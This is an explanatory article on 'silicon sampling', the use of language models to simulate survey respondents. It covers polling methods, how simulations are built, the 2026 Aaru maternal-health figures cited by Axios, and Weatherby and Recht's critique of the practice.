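# Silicon sampling and opinion polls: the 2026 dispute over AI-simulated survey respondents

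## How a poll works and how simulated respondents are made

Silicon sampling means having an AI language model answer survey questions as if it were many different people, then reporting the totals. On 6 April 2026 the New York Times ran a guest essay against it, Weatherby and Recht's *It’s Called Silicon Sampling, and It’s Going to Ruin Public Opinion Polling* (2026). Its main example was an Axios news story that had cited a simulation's output as findings about people. The firms that sell simulations defend them as a fast and cheap way to learn what people think, while many pollsters reject them and defend polls, which also have problems.

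### Random samples and the margin of error

A poll estimates what a population thinks from the answers of a small part of it. The classic design is the random sample, in which every member has the same chance of being selected. This is a special case of the probability sample. *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* (Enns and Marshall, 2026) defines a probability sample as one in which everyone has a known chance of selection above zero. If everyone selected replies, the sample differs from the population only by chance, and a pollster can calculate how large that difference is likely to be.

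The margin of error is that size. For a result p, written as a proportion, from n people, at the usual 95% confidence, it is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of respondents giving an answer and n is the sample size, is the standard error. It measures how far random samples typically fall from the true value, and about 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of it. In a poll of 1,000 people that splits evenly, the case with the widest margin, p(1 − p) is 0.25. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00025, and the square root of that is about 0.0158. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.031, or roughly 3 percentage points, so the pollster reports 50%, plus or minus 3.

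The formula doesn't include the size of the population, so a sample of 1,000 people works as well for the United States as for Ohio. Because n is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many interviews. Doubling a sample of 1,000 reduces the margin by only about one point, according to *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023), a guide from AAPOR, the American pollsters' professional association. According to the guide, each subgroup also has its own margin. If 250 of the 1,000 respondents are Republicans, the formula gives a margin of about 6 points for the Republican figure.

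### Who answers

The formula assumes that the people a pollster selects reply, but nearly all of them now don't. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organization, got answers from 36% of the people it tried to reach by telephone in 1997 and 6% in 2018. Pew's *Response rates in telephone surveys have resumed their decline* (2019) lists heavy robocalling and phones that label survey calls as spam among the possible newer causes. The older reasons are that people are busy, guard their privacy or have no interest in surveys.

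Pew now does most of its American polling online, with a standing panel that it recruits by post. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives the response rate at each stage for a survey in August of that year. Of the people Pew originally approached, 12% answered the recruitment survey. Of those it then invited to join the panel, 74% agreed, and 40% of those who agreed were still active when the August survey began. Of the panel members whom Pew asked to take part in that survey, 92% did. The overall response rate, which is the product of these four rates, was 3%.

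Other good surveys report somewhat different response rates. Enns and Marshall put the range for the most rigorous probability samples at 1.6% to 3.4%. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) reports 7.4%, but that figure multiplies the recruitment rate by the completion rate, with no separate term for members who joined and later dropped out, so it is not quite comparable with Pew's 3%. Much higher rates are still possible with more time. Pew Research Center's *2026 NPORS Methodology Statement* (2026) reports a 30% response rate for a survey that offered a web form, then a paper questionnaire, and also a telephone line, and that stayed open for nearly five months, compared with a week for the August survey.

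A poll with a low response rate can still be accurate if the people who answer hold similar opinions to those who don't. When their opinions differ, the resulting error is called nonresponse bias. Suppose half the country approves of a president, but 2% of approvers answer the pollster, compared with 3% of disapprovers. The poll will show about 40% approval, whether it has 1,000 respondents or 100,000. The larger sample reduces the margin of error but not the bias, because the margin of error covers only the random error that comes from sampling.

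Whether that happens depends on the question. Pew's studies between 1997 and 2016 found little relationship between response rates and accuracy, with exceptions such as volunteering, presumably because people who volunteer are also more willing to answer polls. A high response rate doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *All polls are models now* (Morris, 2026) cites the American National Election Study, an academic survey that had a 36.7% response rate in 2020 but showed Joe Biden ahead by 11.2 points before an election he won by 4.5. Its researchers found that Trump supporters had been less likely to respond, and less likely to finish if they did.

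### Weighting and MRP

Pollsters try to correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting, or counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on traits whose true shares are known. If college graduates make up 50% of a sample but 35% of the population, each graduate counts as 0.7 of a person and everyone else as 1.3. If 60% of the graduates and 40% of the others favor a policy, the raw result is 50% and the weighted result is 47%.

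Real weighting schemes adjust for many traits at once. Pew weighted its August survey to match the population on age, sex, education, race, region, religion, party, internet use, volunteering and whether and how people had voted in 2024, along with several combinations of these. Weighting reduces precision somewhat, since a few heavily weighted people can shift the result. Marist Poll's *Methodology* (2026) for an October survey of 1,448 registered voters in New York State lists a "design effect" of 1.82, meaning that the sampling variance is 1.82 times that of a simple random sample of the same size. The margin of error for a simple random sample would be 2.6 points; multiplying by the square root of 1.82 gives Marist's published 3.5.

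Weighting corrects the balance between groups, but not the differences within a group between people who answer and people who don't. Enns and Marshall describe a case in which weighting makes a poll less accurate, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose graduates and non-graduates each make up half the population, and 50% of graduates but only 30% of non-graduates follow politics, so the true total is 40%. Non-graduates rarely answer, so they make up only a fifth of the sample, and 70% of those who do answer follow politics. The raw poll shows 54%, and weighting non-graduates up to half the sample raises the result to 60%. Morris cites a 2018 Pew study in which even the best adjustment removed only about 30% of the bias in the raw sample.

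Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) is a more elaborate method related to weighting. The pollster divides the population into narrow types, such as women in Utah aged 30 to 44 with a degree, and fits a statistical model that predicts the answer from those traits. The model produces an estimate for every type, even those with few or no respondents. It is called "multilevel" because it moves the estimate for a group with few respondents towards the answers of similar people elsewhere. In the poststratification step, the pollster multiplies each type's estimate by the number of such people in the census, sums the results and divides by the whole population. If type j has Nⱼ people and an estimated share θⱼ in favor, the result is Σ(Nⱼ × θⱼ)/ΣNⱼ. The same calculation over Utah's types alone gives a figure for Utah, which is why the method is popular for estimating opinion in small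 places from one national survey.

### Two kinds of panel

Many online polls draw on a panel, a standing pool of people who have agreed to take surveys. The organization running a probability panel picks homes at random from a list of addresses and writes to them, and nobody can volunteer. People sign themselves up for an opt-in panel, often after seeing an advertisement that offers a reward.

Pollsters disagree about how much this matters. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling, Courtney Kennedy, who heads its work on methods, acknowledges that opt-in polls can match probability polls on a question such as presidential approval among all adults. But she says they have produced false results for young adults and for rare behavior, and that one person can open many accounts and have AI fill in surveys for money. That is fraud against a pollster, whereas in silicon sampling the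 researcher creates the artificial respondents on purpose. Enns and Marshall reply that when two or three people in a hundred answer, the members of a probability panel have in effect selected themselves too. In an analysis of 2024 presidential polls by Enns and others, the average error in the margin between the candidates was 3.3 points for probability polls and 4.1 for the rest, but only 2.3 for non-probability pollsters who were open about their methods or archived their data. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Pew runs a probability panel and Enns and Marshall work for Verasight, a survey firm that sells both kinds of sample.

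Some polls mix the two. Marist reached 273 of the New Yorkers it polled by telephone and 923 by text message, and took the other 252 from online panels whose members it could match to the voter file.

### From profile to percentage

Silicon sampling keeps a poll's questionnaire and final calculations but replaces the human respondents with simulated ones. The term comes from *Out of One, Many*, a 2023 paper by Argyle and colleagues, whom *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) credits with the idea. Commercial firms publish little about their systems. The most detailed public descriptions come from Verasight, which has a stake in whether the method works but publishes its prompts. *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) describes a simple version, and *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes a much more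 ambitious one.

The researcher begins with a set of profiles that together resemble the population. For one simulation, Morris copied the traits of 1,500 people who had just taken a real Verasight survey. For another, Morris and colleagues drew 1,000 adult citizens from the individual records of the American Community Survey, a large census survey, which gave them realistic combinations of age, sex, race, education, income and place. Those records don't include political information, so the team fitted statistical models to about 15,000 earlier Verasight interviews and used them to fill in each simulated person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and main source of news. This kind of simulation therefore still needs a good deal of recent polling, and the team estimates that buying that many interviews would cost $65,000 to $70,000.

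Each profile then goes into a prompt, the text that a language model receives. An illustrative one might read:

> Answer as this person would. She is 58, white, lives in Ohio, finished high school, has a household income of about $45,000 and belongs to no party. Should your state spend more on public transport, even if taxes rise? Reply only with "yes", "no" or "don't know".

A language model learns from an enormous body of text to predict which words come next, and it generates its reply by making such predictions. Any information it has about 58-year-old women in Ohio comes from its training text, the prompt, and any outside material the researcher lets it look up.

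The researcher sends the prompt, stores the reply, and repeats the process for every profile. Most academics ask one question or small block of questions at a time and clear the session in between, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. Others send the whole questionnaire at once. Lam and colleagues tried both methods on a copy of a Singapore survey, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to simulate each of 2,012 real respondents 30 times. Asking question by question took 335 hours of running time and cost about $604. Sending everything in one prompt took 50 hours and cost half as much, or half a cent per completed questionnaire. By comparison, Pew offered each person in its August survey between $5 and $20.

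The model can answer in two forms. In the simpler one, it picks a single option for each profile, and Morris's prompt asked for the most likely one. This can leave out minority views. If 100 similar profiles each have a 65% chance of approving of the president, and the model always gives the likeliest answer, all 100 simulated respondents approve. Morris and colleagues therefore asked for a probability for every option, such as 65% approve, 30% disapprove and 5% don't know, which keeps minority views in the total. Their prompt also told the model that "don't know" should make up 2 to 5% of answers on presidential approval and 18 to 35% on obscure policy questions, so the simulated "don't know" rates partly reflect the researchers' own expectations.

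The last step is to add up the answers, using the same weighting that a pollster would apply to people. Morris and colleagues weighted their profiles to census figures and to the political make-up of Verasight's earlier surveys. In one version, they also had the model research each question and estimate the national result directly. They then shifted every profile's log-odds by the same amount until the total was halfway between its original value and the direct estimate. If the profiles added up to 40% support and the direct estimate was 50%, the published number would be 45%.

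A simulated sample can be any size. For 100,000 profiles, the margin-of-error formula gives 0.3 points, but this would measure only the random variation in which profiles are drawn. It leaves out any mistake the model makes about the people the profiles describe, which is why Silver Bulletin, Nate Silver's polling and forecasting site, calls the term "margin of error" meaningless for a sample of AI agents.

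### The main variants

The simplest simulations use only demographic profiles. Lam and colleagues used 14 facts about each Singaporean, from age and religion to the language spoken at home. Adding party or ideology, as both Verasight studies did, makes a large difference for American politics, where those two traits strongly predict the answers to many questions.

Another approach is to give the profiles news. Aaru, the start-up whose simulation Axios cited, gives each agent the news and information that such a person would probably see. Matching the news to the person matters, because when Morris and colleagues put the same news brief into every prompt, the profiles' answers became more alike and lost much of the variety the method is meant to capture.

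In the strict sense, a digital twin is a simulated respondent built from detailed data about one real person, often their answers to earlier surveys. The British firm Electric Twin works from its customers' data about the audience they want to understand. Its co-founder Ben Warner described the task to Silver Bulletin as having a lot of data on, say, 5,000 people and predicting how they would answer one more question. The term is also used more loosely. The "digital twins" in the title of the 2026 Verasight study are census profiles with estimated politics added, and nobody had interviewed the people behind them about their views.

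Finally, a pollster can interview some people and add simulated respondents to the sample. The Public Sentiment Institute, which Silver Bulletin classes as an amateur firm, added 114 AI agents to 373 human respondents, making agents 23% of the sample. If the people in such a sample split evenly on a question and 70% of the agents said yes, the combined result would be 55% yes. Putting all 487 into the margin-of-error formula would also give a margin of 4.4 points instead of the 5.1 that 373 people justify, even though the pollster had interviewed nobody new. According to Silver Bulletin, even Warner does not find the practice particularly defensible.

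## The Axios maternal health story and the figures it cited

The simulation that Axios cited was part of an advocacy campaign. Heartland Forward, a nonprofit policy group in Bentonville, Arkansas, wants to halve the US maternal mortality rate within five years. The campaign's policy paper, *Healthy Moms, Healthy Babies America* (2026), reports 18.6 maternal deaths from pregnancy or childbirth per 100,000 live births in 2023, compared with an average of 7.5 between 1982 and 1996, and says that 84% of the deaths are preventable. The paper bases its case on health statistics and medical research, not on Aaru's figures. Those appeared separately on 19 March 2026, in a press release and a short results sheet, as evidence that the public supported the campaign.

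### The release and the results sheet

The sheet, Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), reports that 88% of Americans view maternal mortality as a serious problem and 43.6% understand that the US rate is higher than in peer nations. It puts support at 78.8% for more federal funding, 79.2% for employers providing paid maternity leave, and 75.7% for longer coverage after birth under Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. It lists physicians (52.6%) and nurses (52.1%) as the messengers that majorities trust.

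Nearly all of the sheet reads like the summary of an ordinary poll. Its title includes the word "poll", and its "respondents" hold views and "report" experiences. Only a note at the end, headed "About Aaru & this poll", explains that Aaru works by "simulating thousands of individuals built from real demographic and behavioral data". According to the note, this approach is free of bias, respondent fatigue and interviewer effects. A simulation does avoid fatigue and interviewer effects, but a model that is wrong about a group of people will produce biased answers for every profile in that group.

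The press release, Heartland Forward's *New National Research Finds Americans Ready to Act on Maternal Health* (2026), mixes the terms even more closely. It refers to "national research", "the poll" and "respondents", and announces "a clear national mandate". It describes the method near the bottom, crediting Aaru with a "simulation-based polling methodology surveying general-population adults". A reader could easily think that Aaru interviewed adults and then did some computer modeling. The release also mentions "targeted oversamples" in nine Southern states. In a poll, oversampling means interviewing extra people from a small group to get a more precise figure for it. Aaru could create extra profiles for Mississippi, but that would not add any information about people there.

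One of the figures concerns personal experience rather than opinion. According to the sheet, nearly 60% of respondents reported that they or someone close to them had experienced complications in pregnancy or childbirth, rising to 67.7% in rural areas. Simulated respondents have no pregnancies, friends or relatives, so the 60% is at best a model's estimate of how many real people would report such an experience. The release stated that nearly 60% of Americans do report one, and Heartland Forward offered this as proof that the crisis "touches communities nationwide".

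Neither document gives the wording of the questions, the answer options, the dates, the exact number of simulated respondents or the name of the language model Aaru used. They also don't compare the results with a survey of people, although the sheet calls Aaru's data "exceptionally accurate".

The missing answer options affect how to read the 88%. The sheet has a regional breakdown for "extremely serious", which ranges from a little over two in five in the Northeast and on the West Coast to about one in four in Tennessee, Kentucky and Arkansas. So around half of the 88%, or more, must have come from milder answers. If one of those was "somewhat serious", the headline figure reflects much less alarm than it suggests.

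Some of the release's claims have no published figures to support them. Heartland Forward described a "massive, bipartisan groundswell" and wrote that support held "across political lines". But it said the study's fifteen groups were defined by geography, race, gender, insurance status and education, without mentioning party, and the sheet has no results for Republicans or Democrats. The closest result is that 60.1% would feel more confident if politicians of both parties dealt with the issue together. The sheet also describes the fifteen groups differently, as "geographies".

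### What Axios published

Mike Allen, a co-founder of Axios, published an interview the same day with Olivia Walton, who founded Heartland Forward's maternal health center. One sentence of the interview covers Aaru's work. According to the current version, "new findings by Aaru, an AI simulation research firm," show that most people "trust their own doctors and nurses". Allen then quoted Walton as saying that a national effort "would be less well received" than the campaign's plan for the states, so the finding also served to justify the campaign's strategy.

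Axios added the description of Aaru later, with a note at the foot of the story that it "has been updated to note that Aaru is an AI simulation research firm". Axios did not add that Aaru had interviewed nobody, and the sentence still presents the output as findings about what "people" trust. Someone who had never heard of silicon sampling might reasonably assume that the firm had used AI to analyze a survey.

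The sentence also misstates the result. The sheet lists figures for trust in physicians and nurses as messengers about maternal mortality, not for trust in one's own doctor, which is usually much higher. KFF's *Health Information and Trust Polling Dashboard* (2026), from a health policy research organization that polls real people, shows that a large majority of adults have at least "a fair amount" of trust in their doctor for health information. PatientPoint, which sells communication tools to medical practices, put trust in one's own doctor at 83% of patients in September 2025, TechTarget reported. Axios's claim was therefore probably true, but Aaru's figures weren't evidence for it. Both figures were also so close to half that a careful reporter would hesitate to call either one a majority, even if they had come from a random sample of 1,000 people.

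The Axios story ran in March, though later accounts often date it to April, probably because the New York Times essay that made it famous appeared on 6 April. The polling-average site 50+1 (2026) confirms the March date, since it discussed the story the week after it ran. It remarked that the story looked like a write-up of any other poll. The editor's note has no date, but Weatherby and Recht mentioned it in their essay, so Axios must have added it within about two and a half weeks.

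Axios' Northwest Arkansas edition had meanwhile repeated the figures in a 31 March story, *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality*. The story attributed to the nonprofit the finding that "88% of Americans recognize maternal mortality as a serious issue" and did not mention Aaru or simulation. Its claim that awareness is lowest in the communities with the most deaths also came from the simulation.

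The descriptions of the policies also changed. Employers' paid maternity leave on the sheet became "paid leave" in the release and "paid family leave" in the Arkansas story. Longer Medicaid coverage after birth became "Medicaid expansion", a term that usually refers to opening Medicaid to more low-income adults. The difference matters in Arkansas, which has expanded Medicaid in that sense but, as the same story reports, is the only state that hasn't extended coverage after birth from 60 days to a year. Reporters also misdescribe human polls this way, but readers can often look up the questionnaire.

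Heartland Forward kept its original wording. In July a page on its website still introduced the results as those of "a new national poll" and did not mention simulation, and in August the release on the site still called the study a poll. The group had by then become a sponsor of Axios. It paid for a discussion of maternal health on 13 May that two Axios journalists moderated, as Axios (2026) disclosed in its report of the event. Axios' *Future of Health Care* newsletter also disclosed the sponsorship when covering the campaign that month, and denied that the sponsorship had influenced the coverage. There is no evidence that the sponsorship was connected to the March story.

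### The campaign's poll of real voters

In July the same campaign commissioned a poll of people. KAConsulting, the firm of Donald Trump's former campaign manager Kellyanne Conway, surveyed 1,001 registered voters between 12 and 16 July. It found that 77% thought maternal health in America needed to improve. The share rose to 86% after voters heard facts such as the death rate and the proportion of deaths that are preventable. Of 15 policy proposals, 13 had the support of at least 80%. The report in Axios' *Poll* ended with a methodology note giving the sample size, the dates, a margin of error of 3 points and the pollster's use of more than one method to reach people.

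That is more than anyone could learn about the March figures, but the note doesn't explain how KAConsulting found its voters or weighted their answers. The 3-point margin of error is what a simple random sample of that size would have, so it seems to leave out the precision lost to weighting. The 86% comes from voters who had just heard part of the campaign's argument, so it is a poor guide to what the public thinks unprompted.

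News coverage garbled this poll too. Axios reported that the facts had the largest effects on people who knew least about the issue, including Republican women, whose agreement rose by 21 points, and Trump voters, whose agreement rose by 17. Motherly's *Maternal deaths are mostly preventable* contradicts this, reporting that opinion moved "fastest among Democrats, from 65% to 78%", a rise of only 13 points. The Motherly article, which includes an interview with Walton, also describes the July poll as the first time she had been able to put a number on the public's agreement, although Heartland Forward had published more than a dozen percentages in March.

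### Comparing the simulation with human surveys

Heartland Forward hasn't published Aaru's questions, so outsiders can't put them to real people and compare the answers. Several surveys asked about similar things, however. The Harris Poll's *Second Annual State of Maternal Health Report* (2024) reports a survey of about 2,000 adults that tested their knowledge of maternal health. AP-NORC's *Few concerned with declining birthrates* (2025) reports a June 2025 survey of 1,158 members of a probability panel. Gallup's *Nurses Continue to Lead in Honesty and Ethics Ratings* gives results from December 2025. The table sets Aaru's results beside the closest ones from these surveys and some from KFF and the July poll.

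| Subject | Aaru's simulation, March 2026 | Closest human result |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the US death rate | 43.6% understand that it is higher than in peer nations | 40% know that it is one of the highest among developed countries (The Harris Poll) |
| Seriousness | 88% call maternal mortality a serious problem | 77% of voters say maternal health needs to improve (Axios, on the July poll) |
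| Black and white adults | 51.1% and 28.8% are extremely concerned | 61% and 34% call the risks of childbirth a major problem (AP-NORC) |
| Federal action | 78.8% support more federal funding | 55% want better health outcomes for pregnant women to be a high federal priority (AP-NORC) |
| Paid leave | 79.2% support employers providing paid maternity leave | 73% of women and 61% of men support paid family leave, under a federal requirement on employers (AP-NORC) |
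| Coverage after birth | 75.7% support longer Medicaid coverage | 83% of voters support a full year of coverage (Motherly, on the July poll) |
| Physicians and nurses | 52.6% and 52.1% trust them | 57% and 75% rate their honesty and ethics highly (Gallup) |
| The role of the states | Two-thirds prefer state-based initiatives | Fewer than half trust state officials for health information (KFF) |

The best match is on knowledge of the death rate, where the simulation came within 4 points of the human figure and the questions were probably alike. But this is weak evidence that Aaru can predict opinion. Harris had published its 40% figure almost two years earlier, and The Harris Poll's *State of Maternal Health in America Study* (2023) had found the same share the year before that. Either report could have been in a language model's training text, or Aaru could have supplied the figure along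 with its other data. Outsiders can't tell whether the simulation predicted the figure or repeated it unless they know what went into it.

The difference between Black and white adults is also realistic, at 22 points in the simulation and 27 in AP-NORC's survey, on questions that both identify the most worried people. The survey figure is uncertain. If Black adults made up about 12% of AP-NORC's sample, as they do of the population, there were about 140 of them, and their result has a margin of error of at least 8 points. AP-NORC's results had been public for eight months before the release, so Aaru's model may have had access to these too.

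The simulation differs most from the human data on trust in nurses. Gallup found nurses 18 points ahead of physicians, and nurses have led its list of professions in all but one year since 1999. Aaru had physicians ahead by half a point. This could be an error in the simulation, perhaps because the model treats "doctors and nurses" as a single idea, or it could come from the difference in wording. Gallup asked about honesty and ethics in general, and people may consider nurses more honest but expect a physician to know more about why mothers die.

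KFF's findings cast some doubt on Walton's conclusion about the role of the states. KFF found that half of adults trusted the main federal health agencies for health information, and fewer than half trusted their state's officials. People may still want states to run health programs even if they don't believe what state officials tell them, so the results don't contradict each other. But they suggest that the campaign needed better evidence than a simulation before concluding that a national effort would be poorly received.

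The policy questions are harder to compare. Aaru's figure for paid leave is about 12 points above AP-NORC's average for men and women, but AP-NORC asked about a federal mandate, which some people oppose even if they like the benefit. It is also easier to favor more funding for something than to make it a high priority. Aaru's figure for coverage after birth is the lower of the two, possibly because its question named Medicaid. The July poll also covered registered voters, whereas Aaru simulated all adults.

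Figures that happen to agree need the same caution. The Harris Poll surveyed 4,154 adults between 24 and 30 March 2026, just after the release, and found that 88% of women thought the country should do more to make childbirth safer (Atta, 2026, *60% of US Women Face Barriers to Postpartum, Mental Health Care*). Aaru's headline figure was also 88%, but the Harris figure covers only women and comes from a question about what the country should do.

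None of these surveys provides human responses to compare with the results for individual states and regions. The release featured those results prominently, describing a "dangerous irony" that people in places with the most deaths often know least about them. The Arkansas edition of Axios repeated the claim to readers in one of those places. A national sample the size of AP-NORC's would include about ten people from Arkansas. To check the claim, a pollster would have to interview several hundred people there and the same number in a state with fewer deaths.

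## Weatherby and Recht's argument against silicon sampling

Weatherby and Recht made the maternal health figures famous by opening their New York Times essay with them. The newspaper has published the essay under two headlines, *It's Called Silicon Sampling, and It's Going to Ruin Public Opinion Polling* and *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*. Recht used the second when citing the essay in October. Weatherby and Recht don't admire opinion polls, though either headline could give the impression that they do. More than a year earlier, they had written that the survey industry "needs a tear-down".

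### The authors

Leif Weatherby, a scholar of German literature, digital culture and the history of science, founded and directs New York University's Digital Theory Lab. *How to Reason with Words* (2026), the Center for Digital Humanities' notice for a Princeton lecture, lists him as Professor of German, while *Reason without Reason* (2026), a Harvard lecture notice, lists him as Associate Professor. Benjamin Recht is a professor of electrical engineering and computer sciences at Berkeley. In the autumn of 2026, he taught a graduate seminar on forecasting and blogged about each class. Neither is a pollster, though Recht's field is close to the mathematics of prediction.

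Weatherby's 2025 book *Language Machines* argues that large language models generate culture and don't simulate cognition. If so, a model answering as a 58-year-old woman in Ohio produces the kind of text that the culture associates with such women, without reproducing how any of them thinks. The Princeton lecture was about a related worry, that with language models "metaphor too easily slides into metaphysics". The lecture notice doesn't mention polls, but "simulated respondent" is a metaphor that readers could take literally. Weatherby's view doesn't settle whether simulated totals are accurate, because a statistical model can predict how a district will vote without reproducing anyone's thoughts, and perhaps a language model can too.

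Weatherby and Recht had already criticized polls together after the 2024 presidential election. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2025), in *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up*, quotes their article at length to rebut it. They wrote that low response rates and statistical corrections had turned polling into "a special kind of obfuscated punditry" and made it useless. Recht added in a comment, "If you can't randomly sample, you shouldn't survey." Gelman replied that almost no survey of people has ever been a true random sample, and that an average miss of about 2 points in 2024 made polls imperfect but not useless.

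The earlier article poses a problem for the essay, because silicon sampling can't ruin polls that are already useless. But the essay's argument against simulation requires only that interviews with people provide something a model can't, so a reader who sides with Gelman about polls can still agree with it. Anyone who accepts Recht's rule about random samples, however, has to reject Pew's surveys along with Aaru's simulations.

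### The steps of the argument

Recht published a companion post, *Unreal Is Here* (2026), which the Theory of Computing Report carried on 7 April. The essay and the post together present a five-step argument, in which some steps are claims of fact and others are judgments about what polls are for.

| Step | Kind of claim | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| Polling data has value only as a summary of what actual people believe | Value | None, since it depends on what one wants from a poll |
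| Low response rates pushed pollsters towards statistical modeling | Fact | How far modeling determines a poll's results |
| Once people value a poll as a prediction, dropping the interviews looks like the next step | Fact, about history and motives | The reasons that makers of simulations give |
| Simulations add the biases of AI models and can shape opinion instead of reporting it | Fact | Comparisons with real surveys and with elections |
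| Passing simulated results off as findings damages public knowledge | Fact about the effects, value about how much they matter | What happens to simulated results after publication, and whether labels help |

### What a poll is for

The news site Futurism covered the essay in April. Tangermann's *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say* quotes Weatherby and Recht's view that polling data has value only "insofar as it summarizes the beliefs and opinions of actual humans". If this value judgment, the most important in their argument, is right, a simulation fails as a poll however accurate its numbers are.

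The judgment is most convincing when someone uses a poll to speak for the public. Heartland Forward took Aaru's figures as "a clear national mandate". But people give a mandate by expressing a view, and correctly guessing their view doesn't create one, just as a perfect election forecast wouldn't put anyone in office. A blog post written the day after the essay, *What is a public opinion poll without the public* (2026), similarly asks why the public should care about findings from someone who never consulted it.

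The judgment is much less convincing for a company that wants to know which of two slogans will sell more soap, because the company needs the right answer and has no particular reason to care whether it came from people or a model. According to the blog post, simulated respondents are also useful for designing and checking surveys before they go to people. The essay's argument doesn't count against that use, because its target is simulation "in place of the real thing".

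### How models can take over from interviews

The argument's second step starts from the well-documented fall in response rates. Recht (2026), in *Polls Without People*, gives the fullest account of what followed. Weighting can't correct for differences of opinion within a group between those who answer and those who don't. It also relies on a census that has its own nonresponse, and on a sample that includes someone of every type, which almost never happens. Pollsters therefore use a statistical model to set the weights, and they have many models to choose from. According to Recht, the choice can move a result by much more than the published margin of error.

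Models can also predict the answers themselves. Recht describes a technique called survey calibration, which combines a model's prediction with a correction from interviews. Let M be the share of the population that the model expects to say yes. Let D be the average gap, among the people interviewed, between their real answers and the model's predictions for them, after weighting. The estimate is

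M + D

Suppose the model predicts 52% support in the population and 54% among the people interviewed, but only 47% of those interviewed are in favor. D is then −7 points, and the poll reports 45%.

Pollsters do this to gain precision. If the model's predictions account for half of the variance in people's answers, the interviews only have to account for the other half, and a margin of error of 3 points falls to 3 × √0.5, or about 2.1. The better the model is, the smaller D tends to be and the less the interviews seem to add. Someone who trusts the model completely can drop D, skip the interviews and report 52%, but would then never find out about the 7 points in this example. Doing so amounts to silicon sampling with a different kind of model.

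A more cautious method, which statisticians call "doubly robust", uses a second model to estimate how likely each person was to respond, and sets the weights in D accordingly. The estimate is right on average if either model is correct. If the model of answers is correct, the gaps average zero no matter who responds. If the model of responses is correct, the weighted respondents represent the population, so D measures and removes the error in the model of answers.

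In the earlier example, half the country approves of the president, but 2% of approvers and 3% of disapprovers answer the pollster. A pollster who knew those rates would count each approver as 1/0.02, or 50 people, and each disapprover as 1/0.03, or about 33, and would recover the true 50%. But the pollster can't observe how response rates differ by opinion, and has to estimate them from traits such as age and education. Recht objects that both models will be wrong to some extent, and that the method then guarantees nothing.

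This account shows how an honest effort to repair a poll leads towards replacing it. Recht also draws a stronger conclusion, that surveys increasingly reflect what experts believe about society, and cites Morris on polls as models. That conclusion depends on how much the interviews still change the result, and many pollsters would say they change it a great deal.

The word "simulation" makes the comparison look closer than it may be. In the companion post, Recht counted multilevel regression and poststratification as a way of feeding "simulated reality" into a poll, while admitting uncertainty about where simulation ends and prediction begins. *Purposeful Predictions* (2026), a post the Theory of Computing Report carried six days later, took a narrower definition from a 1975 engineering textbook, in which a simulation is a model that someone experiments on to learn what would happen under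 different conditions. By that definition, an ordinary weighted topline isn't a simulation unless the idea is stretched to include what nonrespondents would have said. Aaru's 88% isn't clearly one either, because it estimates what people think now. A study of how opinion would change after a new law would qualify.

### Summary, measurement and prediction

The companion post distinguishes three things a single percentage can mean. Suppose a pollster interviews 1,000 voters and 480 of them support a ballot measure.

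As a summary, 48% describes those 1,000 interviews and can't be wrong unless someone miscounted. As a measurement, it estimates the share of voters in the whole state who support the measure, which requires a sample that resembles the state's voters and a question that captures what they really think. As a prediction, it means the measure will get 48% in November, which also requires guessing correctly who will vote and who will change their minds. Recht complains that pollsters and journalists move from one meaning to the next without noticing that each needs further assumptions.

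Weatherby and Recht aren't entirely careful about this in the essay either. When they say that polling data summarizes people's beliefs, they mean what the companion post calls measurement, because a summary, strictly speaking, covers only the answers of the people interviewed.

As a summary, a silicon sample describes a model's output. As a measurement, it lacks contact with the people whose opinions are in question. It may still be a respectable prediction, since a forecaster can use any method that works. This is why Weatherby and Recht think the media's habit of treating polls as forecasts prepared the way for simulation. If a poll's only job is to predict an election, and a model predicts it as well, then the interviews are an unnecessary expense. Recht blames the "Nate Silverization" of political coverage, a term from the companion post that refers to the forecaster whose election models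 became popular in 2008 and 2012.

This step has two weaknesses, the first of which is historical. Recht (2026) recalls in *Off to the Races* that the magazine *Literary Digest* lost its reputation in 1936, when its straw poll got the presidential election wrong and George Gallup's got it right, and that pollsters using Gallup's methods later wrongly predicted that Thomas Dewey would beat Harry Truman. Newspapers and their readers were therefore judging polls as predictions decades before Silver was born, and nobody concluded that pollsters should stop asking questions. Cheap language models probably explain the timing of silicon sampling better than a change in what the media wanted from polls.

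The other weakness in the argument is that forecasters still use polls. The companion post suggests that someone who only wants to predict is "probably better off not talking to people at all". But the Economist's forecast for the 2026 congressional elections, which Recht discusses in October, combined polls with past results and facts about the candidates. Its makers could have left the polls out, so they evidently thought the polls helped.

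The maternal health figures also fit the story poorly, because there was no election to predict and no official count will ever show what share of Americans consider maternal mortality a serious problem. The customer wanted something that looked like a measurement of opinion and got it without paying for one. Weatherby and Recht describe this simpler motive in the essay's opening paragraphs. Phone polling has become much harder, they consider web polling too uncertain, and simulation removes the slow and expensive part.

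### Bias and influence

*What is a public opinion poll without the public* argues that simulation makes the problem of bias worse. Tangermann attributes this partly to the biases of the AI models and cites research in which models stereotyped groups of people. Recht describes language models as simulations of language. If that is right, they are likely to misrepresent people who write little or whom others write about carelessly.

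A simulation can also inherit the bias of real polls. Morris and colleagues filled in their profiles' politics from interviews. If Republicans had been less willing to take part in those interviews, the profiles would contain too few Republicans, unless weighting had corrected the shortfall. The language model would then add its own errors, which could increase or reduce the total error. If the old polls lean 3 points towards the Democrats and the model leans 2 points the same way, the result is 5 points off. If the model leans 2 points towards the Republicans instead, the result is 1 point off. The claim about bias is therefore plausible, but researchers can only determine the size and direction of the bias by comparing the simulated answers with real surveys.

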